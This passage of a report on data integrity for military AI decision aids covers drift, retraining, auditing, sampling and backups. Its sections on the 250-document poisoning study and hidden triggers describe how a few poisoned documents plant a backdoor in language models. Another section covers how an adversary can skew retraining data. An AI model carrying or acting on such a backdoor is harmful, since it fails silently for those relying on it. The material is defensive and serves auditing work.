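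Euromaidan Press reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, a system trained on its Avengers data analyses over 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets in real time. An average like this is a poor way to detect drift. If striped trucks made up 5% of targets and the system missed every one, the average would fall only from 70% to 66.5%, which could be mistaken for the effect of bad weather. Detection rates need to be broken down by vehicle type, paint and conditions. Maven's early published scores need the same breakdown, and they were already far lower in poor conditions than overall.

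A model that forecasts attacks should be easier to monitor than one that judges intentions, because nobody can count the second model's errors each day. UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks* describes "Model No. 13", which uses past data, weather and the current situation to forecast where, when and how heavily the enemy will use drones near the front. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes that the Ukrainian ministry has published neither the model's accuracy nor the period its data cover. Such a model depends on the enemy's habits, and an enemy who suspects this can change them. But its users know within a day whether the drones came, so they can count its errors every morning.

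### Language models and superseded documents

A language model's training data end at a date called the training cut-off. Its general knowledge of enemy forces stops there and becomes older every day the model stays in service. Users may not notice, because their questions rarely contain a date and the model answers just as fluently from old reports. The screen should show the cut-off beside the answer. A change of supplier can move the cut-off by months in either direction.

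Retrieval is supposed to solve this by giving the model current documents, but document collections also contain old ones. In *HoH* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues tested how outdated passages in search results affect language models' answers. They used software to find facts that had changed between versions of a text and turned them into questions. The outdated passages substantially lowered accuracy, partly by distracting the models from the correct information, and could mislead a model even when it also had the current information. The questions were about general facts, not weapons, but nothing about military documents suggests they would be safer, and an old intelligence assessment often looks exactly like its replacement.

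An office can run the same kind of test on its own collection. Staff write 50 questions whose answers changed in the last three months and put them to the aid each week. If six answers give the old figure, staff check which passages the search returned for those questions. If the current document was missing, the index is at fault. If the search returned both documents and the model used the older one, staff can put the date in front of every passage, or have the software remove superseded documents before the model receives them. Removal is safer because it doesn't depend on the model using the date correctly. But someone must record which document replaces which, and this is difficult because a new assessment often revises only a couple of paragraphs of an old one.

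The NSA recommends storing data in a signed database to which users can only add, so that nobody can alter earlier records unnoticed, but it accepts that staff may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. An office can meet both needs by keeping every version in an archive and only current ones in the search index.

### Retraining without losing old skills

Once staff have established that a model is behind, developers can respond in several ways.

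| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on old and new data | Old conditions stay in the training set | Slow and costly, and a few new examples may have little effect |
| Fine-tune the existing model on new data only | Fast, and needs few examples | The model can lose older skills |
| Fine-tune on new data mixed with a sample of the old | Nearly as fast, with less loss | Somebody must keep the old data and choose the sample |

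Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the training software adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its errors on those examples. The model uses largely the same numbers to recognise striped trucks and green ones. If the new set contains only striped trucks, the procedure doesn't check whether an adjustment has made the model worse at recognising green ones. The model can then lose the old skill without warning, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

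Suppose a model recognises 90% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones, and a fifth of the enemy's trucks are striped, so it recognises 80% overall (all figures are invented). After fine-tuning on striped trucks alone, it recognises 88% of striped trucks but only 70% of green ones, and the total drops to about 74%. A developer who tested it only on striped trucks would see a large improvement and miss the overall decline. If fine-tuning on a mixture instead gives 84% on striped trucks and 88% on green ones, the total rises to about 87%. The enemy can also exploit a model's forgetting of green trucks by going back to green paint after the other side has retrained.

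The sample of old data should therefore favour rare and dangerous cases instead of being chosen at random. If 1 in 1,000 old examples shows an attack by a small swarm, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Retraining from scratch avoids having to choose a sample and may be quick enough for the small models that Ukrainian companies use, but it is not an option for a large language model owned by a supplier.

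Fast adaptation also helps an enemy who wants to mislead the model. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 40 small swarms were hostile and the alarm threshold was 15%. If all examples count equally, the enemy must fly 94 harmless swarms to silence the alarm. If each new example counts three times, 32 are enough. If developers fine-tune the model on recent recordings alone, the 20 old attacks drop out of the training data, and a handful of harmless flights could be enough. The National Academies' committee likewise warned that an adversary can manipulate training data when developers update a model after deployment.

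Developers can limit the damage by capping the number of recent harmless swarms they admit. With a cap of 40, the hostile share cannot fall below 20 in 80, or 25%, however many the enemy flies. If the enemy really has stopped attacking in small swarms, the aid will keep raising false alarms for a long time, but on a warship a false alarm is usually better than a missed attack.

Developers could also leave the old model unchanged and run a small new one beside it, with an alert to the operator if either detects a truck. The old model isn't retrained, so it can't forget what it learned, but the two models' false alarms add up. If each wrongly flags 5% of civilian trucks, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will flag almost 10%. Ukraine's drones search for targets on roads that civilians also use, and De Cubber warned that a model trained on military buses must not label school buses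 as military. Any retraining that teaches a model to accept more varied appearances runs this risk, so developers should measure false alarms on civilian vehicles as well as detections when they test the new version.

Until the new version is ready, staff can restrict what the old one does. An officer who learns that small swarms have begun to attack can have the aid label every small swarm "unknown" and pass it to a human. This change takes hours if the designers allowed for it. The crew will then have more contacts to judge, which they can manage for a few weeks but probably not for a year.

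## Auditing data for errors and tampering

Retraining helps a model only if the new examples are sound, and an aid that looks up stored records depends just as much on the quality of those records. An audit is an organised check of whether anyone has altered the data, whether it is correct, and whether it is still current. These questions need different tests, and a record can pass one test and fail the others.

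### Unaltered, right and current

To check for changes, an auditor computes a hash of each file and compares it with one saved when the file was approved. The saved hashes belong on a separate system, because an intruder who can replace both a file and its hash can make them match. A digital signature is harder to fake. The person who approves a file uses a secret key to turn its hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can change the file but can't sign the new version. An insider who has the key can sign an altered file, so the auditor also compares the access log with the list of approved changes and asks about any change not on the list.

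A record with a valid signature can still be wrong. To check it, an analyst has to compare it with evidence that doesn't come from the record or its source. The analyst should also write down their own label before seeing the recorded one.

Auditors check whether each fact is current by comparing the date it was last observed with the age limit for that kind of fact. They should treat a record with no observation date as expired.

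The Minab record would probably have passed the tampering test and failed the other two. The other records in this table are invented.

| Record | Unaltered? | Right? | Within its age limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School in Minab, still listed as part of a naval base | Yes, as far as anyone has reported | No | No |
| Missile range assessed last week at 180 km, which an intruder changed to 120 km | No | No | Yes |
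| Warehouse that an analyst mistook for a barracks in last week's image | Yes | No | Yes |
| Barracks last observed in 2013 and still a barracks | Yes | Yes | No |

Software can check the hashes and dates of every record overnight. Checking whether a label is right takes people and fresh evidence, so most offices can do it only for a sample. An office that reports only the automated checks could truthfully claim that 99.9% of its records passed an audit, even if nobody had checked whether any of the labels were right.

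### The NSA's ten steps

The NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The guidance lists ten general steps, and an auditor could turn each into a request for evidence.

| Step | What an auditor could ask for |
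|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | The origin and full change history of a sampled record |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Matching hashes from before and after a transfer |
| 3. Sign trusted revisions | The signature of the person who made each change |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Proof that sensitive processing runs in isolation |
| 5. Classify data and control access | A list of everyone who can edit the data, with reasons |
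| 6. Encrypt data | The encryption used in storage, in transit and during processing |
| 7. Store data securely | Certificates for the storage devices |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | The method for masking sensitive details |
| 9. Delete data securely | Erasure records for retired drives |
| 10. Keep assessing risks | The latest assessment and what changed because of it |

Most of these steps protect data from theft or interference. Only the first directly addresses whether a source is accurate, and none limits how old the data can be.

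The guidance then covers three areas of risk in more detail. On the supply chain, it recommends verifying a data set before accepting it and signing it on arrival. If somebody later crops an image or makes another lasting change, the new version should be stored as a separate entry with a note of the change. Engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. This seems the most useful rule in the document, because it catches tampering at the last point where cleaning the files is enough to fix the problem.

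Data from the public web need extra checks because a page can change after someone adds it to a list of approved material. The NSA wants the list's compiler to attach a hash of the original content, and users to discard anything that no longer matches its hash. For material without such a list, it suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. That makes deception harder, but an auditor should still check whether the sites copied one another.

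Suppliers of language models normally don't share their training data, so the guidance advises buyers to ask for certification that the data contained nothing *known* to be compromised. A supplier that never checked its data could honestly sign this certification. Evidence of how the supplier filtered its data, with test results, would be more useful, and the NSA also suggests asking for it.

The recommendations on poisoned data include searching for anomalies before every training or fine-tuning run, checking that the descriptions attached to the data are complete, and removing duplicates. If a collection holds 50 copies of one mislabelled image, the model trains on the same mistake 50 times. If some of the copies end up in the test set, the model scores well for repeating the mistake. Copies with a slightly different crop are harder to find, because their hashes differ.

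The advice for drift, the remaining risk area, is to monitor inputs and outputs and retrain with current data. This does little to correct an outdated entry in a target database.

### What government auditors have examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives more attention to whether data are right. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out an accountability framework with four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each comes with practices and with questions that auditors can ask an agency. GAO summarises the data principle as ensuring "quality, reliability, and representativeness" in data sources and processing, and the monitoring principle as keeping a system reliable and relevant over time. Representativeness matters for the destroyer in the 2021 hazard analysis, because its records were accurate but included no case of a small swarm attacking. An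 auditor could use GAO's framework to check that data are accurate and current, and the NSA's to check for tampering.

The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) has concentrated on security. Its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) covered four parts of the department and two contractors, which did not consistently enforce strong passwords, produce reports of system activity, scan their networks for viruses or look for unusual behaviour. Among other things, DoD OIG told the chief information officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps to correct weaknesses in the monitoring of users. These gaps are serious because without activity reports, auditors have less evidence for reconstructing a change to the data. But the audit was meant to assess governance and security controls, so even a perfect result would not have shown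 that the data were accurate.

A more recent audit by the inspector general examined Advana, a Pentagon platform that gathers data from 437 systems. MeriTalk reports that the department's chief digital and AI office had failed to implement several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. Connections are worth auditing because a record can be correct in the source database and wrong in the copy. Comparing hashes of the data before and after a transfer would reveal damage in transit. If the transfer is meant to convert units or formats, the hashes will differ anyway, so the auditor has to compare the values themselves.

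### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of records is bad and an auditor draws *n* of them at random from a large collection. The chance that every record in the sample is good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad record, that figure must fall to 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small shares, this is close to 3/*p*. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the bad records they see, which doubles the number of records they need to check.

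| Share of bad records | Sample for a 95% chance of meeting one | Sample if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.0025% (250 in 10 million) | about 120,000 | about 240,000 |

Planting known errors in the data can show which column applies. If the reviewers find 10 of 20 planted errors, the last column applies. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a building wrongly placed in the middle of the sea is easier to spot than a clinic still listed as a barracks.

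If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 299 records, and would have noticed any, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A database of 100,000 records could still contain almost 1,000 wrong ones. If the reviewers find six errors instead, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

### Where random sampling fails

Random sampling is a good way to measure common errors, but it can easily miss a single one. If one label in a list of 1,000 targets is wrong, a sample of 299 has only a 30% chance of including it. An auditor would need to check 950 targets for a 95% chance, so it makes more sense to check the whole list. A manager can use random sampling to decide whether a database needs work, but not to confirm that a list of places aircraft are about to bomb has no errors.

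Errors also come in batches, as when software applies the wrong conversion to everything that arrived on one night. Suppose a database consists of 50 batches of 2,000 records each, and every record in one batch is wrong. A random sample of 50 records has a 64% chance of including at least one bad record. A sample of one record from each batch is the same size and is certain to include one.

Deliberate tampering is the hardest problem for an audit to detect, because an intruder who wants to protect one missile site needs to change only that record and will presumably make the change look ordinary. Poisoned training data pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a few hundred examples can be enough to affect a model trained on billions of words.

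### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker has to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, as researchers generally assumed until recently, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Under that assumption, the amount of poisoned text would have to grow with the model, which would make large models harder to attack. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

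Researchers trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

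The result was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The models wrote normally unless the input contained the trigger phrase, in which case they produced gibberish. A decision aid with a backdoor could therefore do well in every ordinary test and fail in the situation the attacker had chosen.

A percentage threshold gives little protection against this. An office that accepts 0.1% bad documents in a collection of 10 million would allow 10,000, which is 40 times the number that worked in the experiments. For a 95% chance that its sample includes at least one of 250 bad documents, the office would have to check about 120,000. Reading them at a minute each would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and the reader might not recognise a bad document. Even if the reader found one, up to 249 others would remain.

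Sampling is much more practical for the small, specialised sets that developers use in fine-tuning. If 250 of 25,000 examples (1%) are bad, a random sample of about 300 will probably include at least one. Fine-tuning data need this check because Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

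These results also weaken the case for one of the NSA's recommendations, which is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Mixing in more clean data made little difference in the experiments. Further training on clean data *after* the poisoned examples slowly weakened the backdoor, so that may be a better way to use the clean data. However, the rate of decline varied, and the researchers drew no general rule.

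The study has limits that matter for military use. The main attack made models produce gibberish, and a subtler effect, such as a lower threat score for one kind of ship, might take more or fewer poisoned examples. The largest model was small compared with today's commercial systems. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that companies use to make their models useful and safe. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from minimal exposure. There is therefore no reason to expect size alone to protect a model, although nobody should treat 250 poisoned examples as a fixed threshold.

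The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in a commercial model's training data. An enemy would find it harder to add text to a classified collection. This protects a model that the military trains itself, but not a commercial model that a contractor has connected to a military platform.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

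Testing the finished model instead of reading its training data could miss a backdoor, because testers would have to guess the trigger. The National Academies' committee called it intractable to test against every possible trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that, according to some research, hidden behaviours can persist even after red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the system to find its weaknesses. Checking the training labels would also miss some backdoor attacks, because they leave every label correct.

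The committee's answer was to make the data hard to reach and to monitor the model while it runs. A monitor is separate software that raises an alarm when performance falls outside its normal range. Testers can simulate a backdoor failure to check whether the monitor detects it. Monitoring works for a failure that is visible at once, such as gibberish. It is less promising for an aid that ranks one launcher too low, since the monitor would need another way to determine the right rank.

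### Better ways to find bad data

Records of where each document came from can greatly reduce the number an auditor has to read. In an invented example, 2,000 accounts have contributed 10 million documents, and all 250 poisoned ones came from a single account that contributed 500. An auditor who reads ten documents from each account reads 20,000 instead of 120,000. Half of the bad account's documents are poisoned, so the chance that the ten include at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The auditor can then search the rest of that account. An attacker could spread the documents over many accounts, so auditors should also group them by date of arrival and original publisher.

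Restricting write access reduces the number of places where tampering can start. Most users of a target database need to read it and report doubts, but few need to change entries. For important fields, one person can propose a change and another approve it. The add-only ledger that the NSA recommends can include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The database administrator should not also control the ledger, because one person could then recalculate the later hashes to hide an edit.

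Software can also search for outliers, records that differ sharply from the rest. If most anti-ship missiles in a table have ranges between 100 and 300 kilometres, an entry of 1,800 may have an extra zero. The NSA suggests using such searches to find and remove suspicious data points before training. Automatic removal would be a mistake for a military aid, because records of rare attacks are outliers too, and deleting them would give the aid the same blind spot as the destroyer's. The software should instead flag outliers for a person to review. It will still miss any poisoned example that resembles the other records.

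Developers can look for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four, and use it to label the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. They then review the examples where the model most confidently predicts a label different from the recorded one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images are mislabelled and the team has time to review 500. A random selection would include about 10 of the errors. If ranking the images by the model's confidence in a different label puts 60% of the errors in the first 500, the team finds 120. The method works badly when the same mistake is repeated throughout the data. If every school bus is labelled "military bus", the model learns to predict that label too.

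### Comparing different models

Several models can also check one another. Neil Rowe of the Naval Postgraduate School studied this as a defence against an enemy who manipulates what sensors record. He reasoned that such an enemy usually prepares inputs to fool a neural network, and that the same inputs will rarely fool a different kind of model. In *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he used US Coast Guard tracking data to predict ships' types from ten features of their tracks. He then altered the data by varying amounts and compared eight machine-learning methods.

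Large changes sharply reduced the accuracy of some methods, including a simple neural network, but the accuracy of a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) fell only from 100% to 99.7%. One simple statistical method did 70% worse when Rowe shifted the data one way than when he shifted it equally far the other way. A team that tested changes in only one direction could have missed this. The random forest's perfect starting score calls for some caution, because the test tracks may have been very similar to the training tracks. The data also included few military ships, which were among the hardest to classify.

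An office would first measure how often its models normally disagree. If two models usually give different answers for 4 tracks in 100 and then differ on 15 of the next 100, somebody should inspect those 15. The disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and a new type of ship could cause it as easily as an enemy tampering with the data.

However, Rowe's method relies on models trained on trusted data. If the training data are poisoned, all the models can learn the same falsehood and give matching wrong answers. To check the training data, developers can train several copies of one model, leaving out a different source each time. If the copy trained without one patrol's recordings classifies small swarms as dangerous and all the other copies classify them as harmless, developers should inspect that patrol's recordings. This would be far too expensive for a large language model, but a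 small recognition model may need only a few extra training runs.

### The Army's missing logs

Many of these methods depend on a record of who did what. An early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, had no such record. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and others as partners. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

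*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that any authorised user could open all the platform's applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the platform kept no log of what users did. The Army had also not assessed the security of some outside applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed assessment.

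The memo was mainly about people seeing or misusing secrets, but missing logs would be just as damaging if someone changed a record. Suppose a hash check shows that the recorded position of a friendly unit changed overnight. Without a log, the auditor can't tell whether the unit moved, a clerk made a typing error or an intruder altered the record, and can't find the other records that the same person touched. Turning on logging afterwards doesn't recover the history of earlier changes.

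Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated state of the programme, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. According to The Sunday Guardian, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that many of the problems took only days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had problems. The quick repairs suggest that the review worked, and they are also a reason to carry out such a review before soldiers put real data into a system.

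Officials told Axios that by August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously, and that monitoring tools had automatically isolated an oddly behaving application during a test (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). By then the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Scanning can catch a faulty or hostile program, but it won't catch an authorised user who enters a false position through a program that works properly. To catch that, auditors still need logs of individual changes and someone to read them.

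### Who should audit, and how often

The people who maintain a database should run the automatic checks, because they can fix a failure fastest, but they shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether their labels are right. An analyst who misread an image once may misread it again, and a manager who is judged on having a low error rate has a reason not to search thoroughly for errors. The software's supplier is also a poor choice to judge the labels. Palantir has said it isn't responsible for the data in Maven, and it may not have independent intelligence to check the data against.

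The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is poorly placed to do the audits because it was due to take over the administration of Maven by the end of September 2026 and would be checking a platform it runs. Its duties have also been unsettled. A DoD OIG evaluation announced in November 2024 found that the office was overdue in producing AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, and that the delays affected its roles and responsibilities for data. A small team from another intelligence agency, with its own access to imagery and no part in choosing targets, would be a better auditor.

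The NSA ties its most important checks to events, such as data arriving or a training run starting. The other intervals below are judgements, and an office should shorten them if its audits keep finding errors.

| Check | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Staff who maintain the data | On arrival, before every training run, and daily for reference data |
| Expired or missing observation dates | Staff who maintain the data | Daily, for every record |
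| Access logs and editing rights | A security team outside the data office | Weekly for logs, and whenever someone changes jobs for rights |
| A sample of labels against independent evidence | Analysts from another agency | Every three months, and when war becomes more likely |
| Every label on a planned strike list | Analysts who did not propose the targets | Before a commander approves the list |
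| The audits themselves | The inspector general | Yearly, and after any serious error |

The auditors also need the authority to make a doubtful record expire immediately. Without it, a finding can end up in a system that the people choosing targets never see, as the 2019 remarks on Minab did. Repairing the record can take longer, particularly if a model has already learned from it.

To detect a careless audit, the inspector general could have a competent reviewer use fresh evidence to recheck a random sample of 59 labels that the auditors had passed, rather than repeat the whole audit each year. If at least 5% of the passed labels were wrong, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label.

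## Backing up data and restoring a clean copy

When an auditor finds a wrong missile range in a database, the quickest way to correct it is usually to take the right value from an older copy, if the database once held it. To do this, the office must have kept the copy where the error couldn't spread to it, and must know how to restore it.

### What to save together

An office needs to back up all the parts of a decision aid, including its labels and training code, as a set, because files from different versions may not match even if they are undamaged. Suppose the number 3 meant "hostile" in last year's labels but means "unknown" in this year's. If an administrator restores last year's labels but keeps this year's training code, the resulting model will treat known attackers as unknowns.

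| Item | Why a restoration needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw data, such as images and sensor recordings | Developers can label them again if the labels prove wrong |
| Labels | Without them, analysts must repeat months of work |
| Reference records, such as weapon ranges and no-strike lists | The aid looks them up for every recommendation |
| Training code and settings | Developers can't repeat a training run without them |
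| Model weights, the numbers inside a trained model | The office can put an earlier model back into service without retraining |
| Test sets | They show whether the rebuilt aid performs as the old one did |
| Log of changes | It lets staff reapply good updates made after the copy |

A short file called a manifest can list the version and hash of every item in the backup set, so an administrator can see which labels and settings produced a given model. Test sets need their own folder. NSA guidance calls for training and evaluation data that don't overlap, and if a hurried restoration merges the folders, staff could end up testing a model on data it was trained on.

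An office that rents a commercial language model usually can't copy its weights, but it can save the model's version name, its instructions, the document index and a set of test questions with the model's answers. It should also ask the supplier how long the old version will stay available, because the office can't restore a version the supplier has withdrawn.

### Why a live duplicate is not enough

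Many systems keep a replica, a second database that receives every change within moments. The replica keeps the service running if a machine breaks, but it does not protect against a bad change, because it receives that change too.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this problem in January 2023 with its Notices to Air Missions, which tell pilots about closed runways, faulty navigation aids and restricted airspace. Late on 10 January the system became unreliable, and engineers tried switching to a backup database, according to *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). But a contractor had accidentally deleted files from the main database, and the system had immediately copied the deletions to the FAA's three backups in two cities, Federal News Network reports. By early morning the service seemed to have recovered, but formatting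 problems persisted and staff had to rebuild the databases. Nolen stopped all departures in the United States from about 7:15 to 9:07 a.m.

The FAA outage disrupted more than 11,000 flights, and attempts to restore deleted files contributed to it, according to TravelPulse's *FAA Adopts New Safeguards After System Failure Delayed, Canceled Flights* (2023). That is a good reason to restore data onto a separate machine and check it before connecting that machine. On 11 January the FAA (2023) traced the outage to a damaged file, but on 19 January it announced that contract staff had deleted files while fixing the link between the main database and a backup. An administrator who picks a restore point on the first day may therefore be relying on the wrong explanation.

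The FAA now requires at least two people to be present for work on the database and delays updates to one of the backups by an hour, according to Fox Business' *FAA tells lawmakers it made several changes*. The delay helps only if somebody notices the fault within the hour, which is plausible when a whole service fails but not when one missile range is wrong. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for a totally separate backup, and the agency put a backup system in place in July 2024, according to the Office of Senator Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Capito, Colleagues Press Administration on Recent FAA System Outages*.

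Versioned copies deal with slower faults. Each save creates a new dated copy and keeps the earlier ones, so an administrator can restore a version from weeks or months ago. An intruder or a careless administrator could still delete them all, so some copies should be unalterable. Some storage systems block changes and deletions by any user until a set date, and locking a disk in a cupboard has much the same effect. An unalterable copy also preserves any errors in the data, so its value depends on whether the office made it before the corruption began.

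### Copies in another building

A fire on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service, a state data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, tested the country's backups. State auditors found that two unlicensed firms had been replacing batteries without switching off the power to the battery rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Five months before the fire, an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. Military data centres have even stronger reasons to restrict access, so they need inspectors with security clearances.

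The South Korean data centre fire destroyed 96 systems. Only one, the G-Drive where civil servants kept their work files, had no backup, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, which cites the newspaper Chosun. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that G-Drive held 858 terabytes and that about 191,000 people in 74 agencies lost what they had stored there, though other reports give very different numbers of users. The same article says the drive was too large and slow to back up externally.

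Size alone is a weak excuse for not backing up the files. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte a second, the first full copy would take about ten days, and later copies would need only the files that had changed. Slower storage would take longer, but there were years in which to make the copy. The same excuse would be tempting for a military archive of drone video, because the largest archives cost the most to duplicate.

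None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server ready to take over, so staff had to find or build machines before they could use the backed-up data. The government needed 95 days to restore everything. A commander should therefore ask whether a backup exists and how long it takes to restore.

The centre also did not have an accurate count of the systems it had to restore. Officials had been counting 647 affected systems, but two weeks after the fire they recovered their internal management system and found that the number was 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The list of systems, the manifests and the keys to encrypted copies belong in another building, along with the instructions for using them.

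### Trial restorations and the federal controls

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be unreadable. On 6 June 2016 a crash corrupted the database that the US Air Force's inspector general used to track complaints and investigations. The database held about 100,000 records going back to 2004. According to an early account, reposted as Packet Storm's *Database Corruption Erases 100,000 Air Force Investigation Records*, a spokeswoman said the way the database was backed up had prevented the Air Force and its contractor, Lockheed Martin, from recovering the data.

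That account proved too pessimistic, as the U.S. Air Force's *AF recovers data after Automated Case Tracking System outage* (2016) announced a full recovery on 15 June. The Air Force's cyber unit and another contractor, Oracle, had joined the effort, according to Air Force Times (2016), and engineers kept the database offline until they were sure it was stable. The Air Force did not explain how the engineers recovered the records. Still, its staff spent more than a week not knowing whether the records could be recovered, which they would probably have learned from a trial restoration before the crash.

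US federal agencies choose their safeguards from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reprints the backup control, CP-9, which covers users' data, system software and documentation. Enhancements to CP-9 add stricter requirements, and NIST Mapper lists which of them apply by default to systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

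| Control | Requirement | Default for |
|---|---|---|
| CP-9 | Make backups and protect them | Low, moderate and high |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backups are readable and intact | Moderate and high |
| CP-9(2) | Restore selected functions from a sample of the backup | High |
| CP-9(3) | Store critical information separately | High |
| CP-9(5) | Transfer copies to another site | High |
| CP-9(6) | Maintain a redundant secondary system | None |
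| CP-9(7) | Require two people to authorise deletion | None |
| CP-9(8) | Protect backups with cryptography | Moderate and high |

Military systems can follow their own selection from the catalogue, but under the defaults, an aid that officials rate as moderate could comply without anyone ever restoring it from backup. Ratings also affect safeguards in aviation. At the time of the outage, the FAA classed its notice system as "mission support", which carries fewer engineering controls than "safety critical". Any aid that recommends targets should have trial restorations and a two-person rule for deletion, whatever its rating.

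The guidance on CP-9(1) in graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5* suggests comparing a random sample of files from the backup site with the originals. This detects a damaged copy, but not an error present in both the copy and the original. Staff should also check each file's hash against the one they saved on the day of the backup. A companion control, CP-10, requires recovery to a "known state", but a database in a known state can still contain errors, even if half its missile ranges are wrong.

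Cruz and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a disaster. These can reveal that nobody knows who may order a restoration. But only trying a restoration on spare machines will reveal that a key is lost, or that a system takes 30 hours to restore when commanders need it back in six.

### A corruption found after 45 days

Suppose a faulty import program starts putting wrong weapon ranges into a database on 20 February, and an auditor discovers the error on 6 April. The office keeps daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for a year. The oldest daily copy dates from 7 March, so every daily copy is corrupt, as are the monthly copies from 1 March and 1 April. The latest clean copy is from 1 February and is 64 days old.

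Keeping a different mixture of copies would have helped.

| Copies kept | Number of copies | Last clean copy | Age on 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 daily, 12 monthly | 42 | 1 February | 64 days |
| 14 daily, 16 weekly, 12 monthly | 42 | 15 February | 50 days |
| 60 daily, 12 monthly | 72 | 19 February | 46 days |

Replacing some daily copies with weekly ones saves two weeks of updates that would otherwise be lost, and it takes no extra storage. Keeping 60 daily copies instead would save only four more days of updates. With the weekly schedule, an office that finds an error after 20 days could lose up to an extra week of updates. An office whose audits take months to find an error should accept that risk.

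The administrator's most urgent task on 6 April is to suspend automatic deletion, so that the clean copy doesn't expire during the investigation. The administrator should also keep the corrupt database, on a machine that nobody uses for operations. It is evidence, and it contains every good update since February.

Staff then load the 1 February copy onto an isolated system. The copy has none of the false ranges, but it describes the enemy as of 1 February. If enemy tactics change every 60 days on average, the freshness formula gives a 64-day-old entry only a 34% chance of being current. The aid should show such entries as expired until staff update them.

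The log lets staff restore the good changes to the clean copy without the bad ones. In an invented example, it records 1,200 changes since 1 February. The faulty program entered 90 false ranges, and software used them to calculate another 60 values. Staff set those 150 changes aside, check the signatures on the other 1,050 and a sample of their contents, and then replay them in their original order. They look up the 90 ranges again at the source and then rerun the 60 calculations. At ten minutes each, the 150 corrections take 25 hours.

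Comparing the rebuilt database with the corrupt one provides a further check. The two should differ only in those 150 records. Any other difference means that someone, possibly an intruder, changed a record without leaving an entry in the log.

The date of 20 February is an estimate. To test whether the February copy is clean, staff can load the 1 January copy, replay January's log and compare the result with the 1 February copy. A match rules out unlogged changes in January, but a false entry logged in the normal way would appear in both.

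If staff can prove from the log that one program caused all the damage, they can correct the 150 records without restoring the whole database. This is much quicker, but any damage they haven't found will remain. A full rebuild is safer if an intruder had access or the log has gaps.

### What to delete when space runs out

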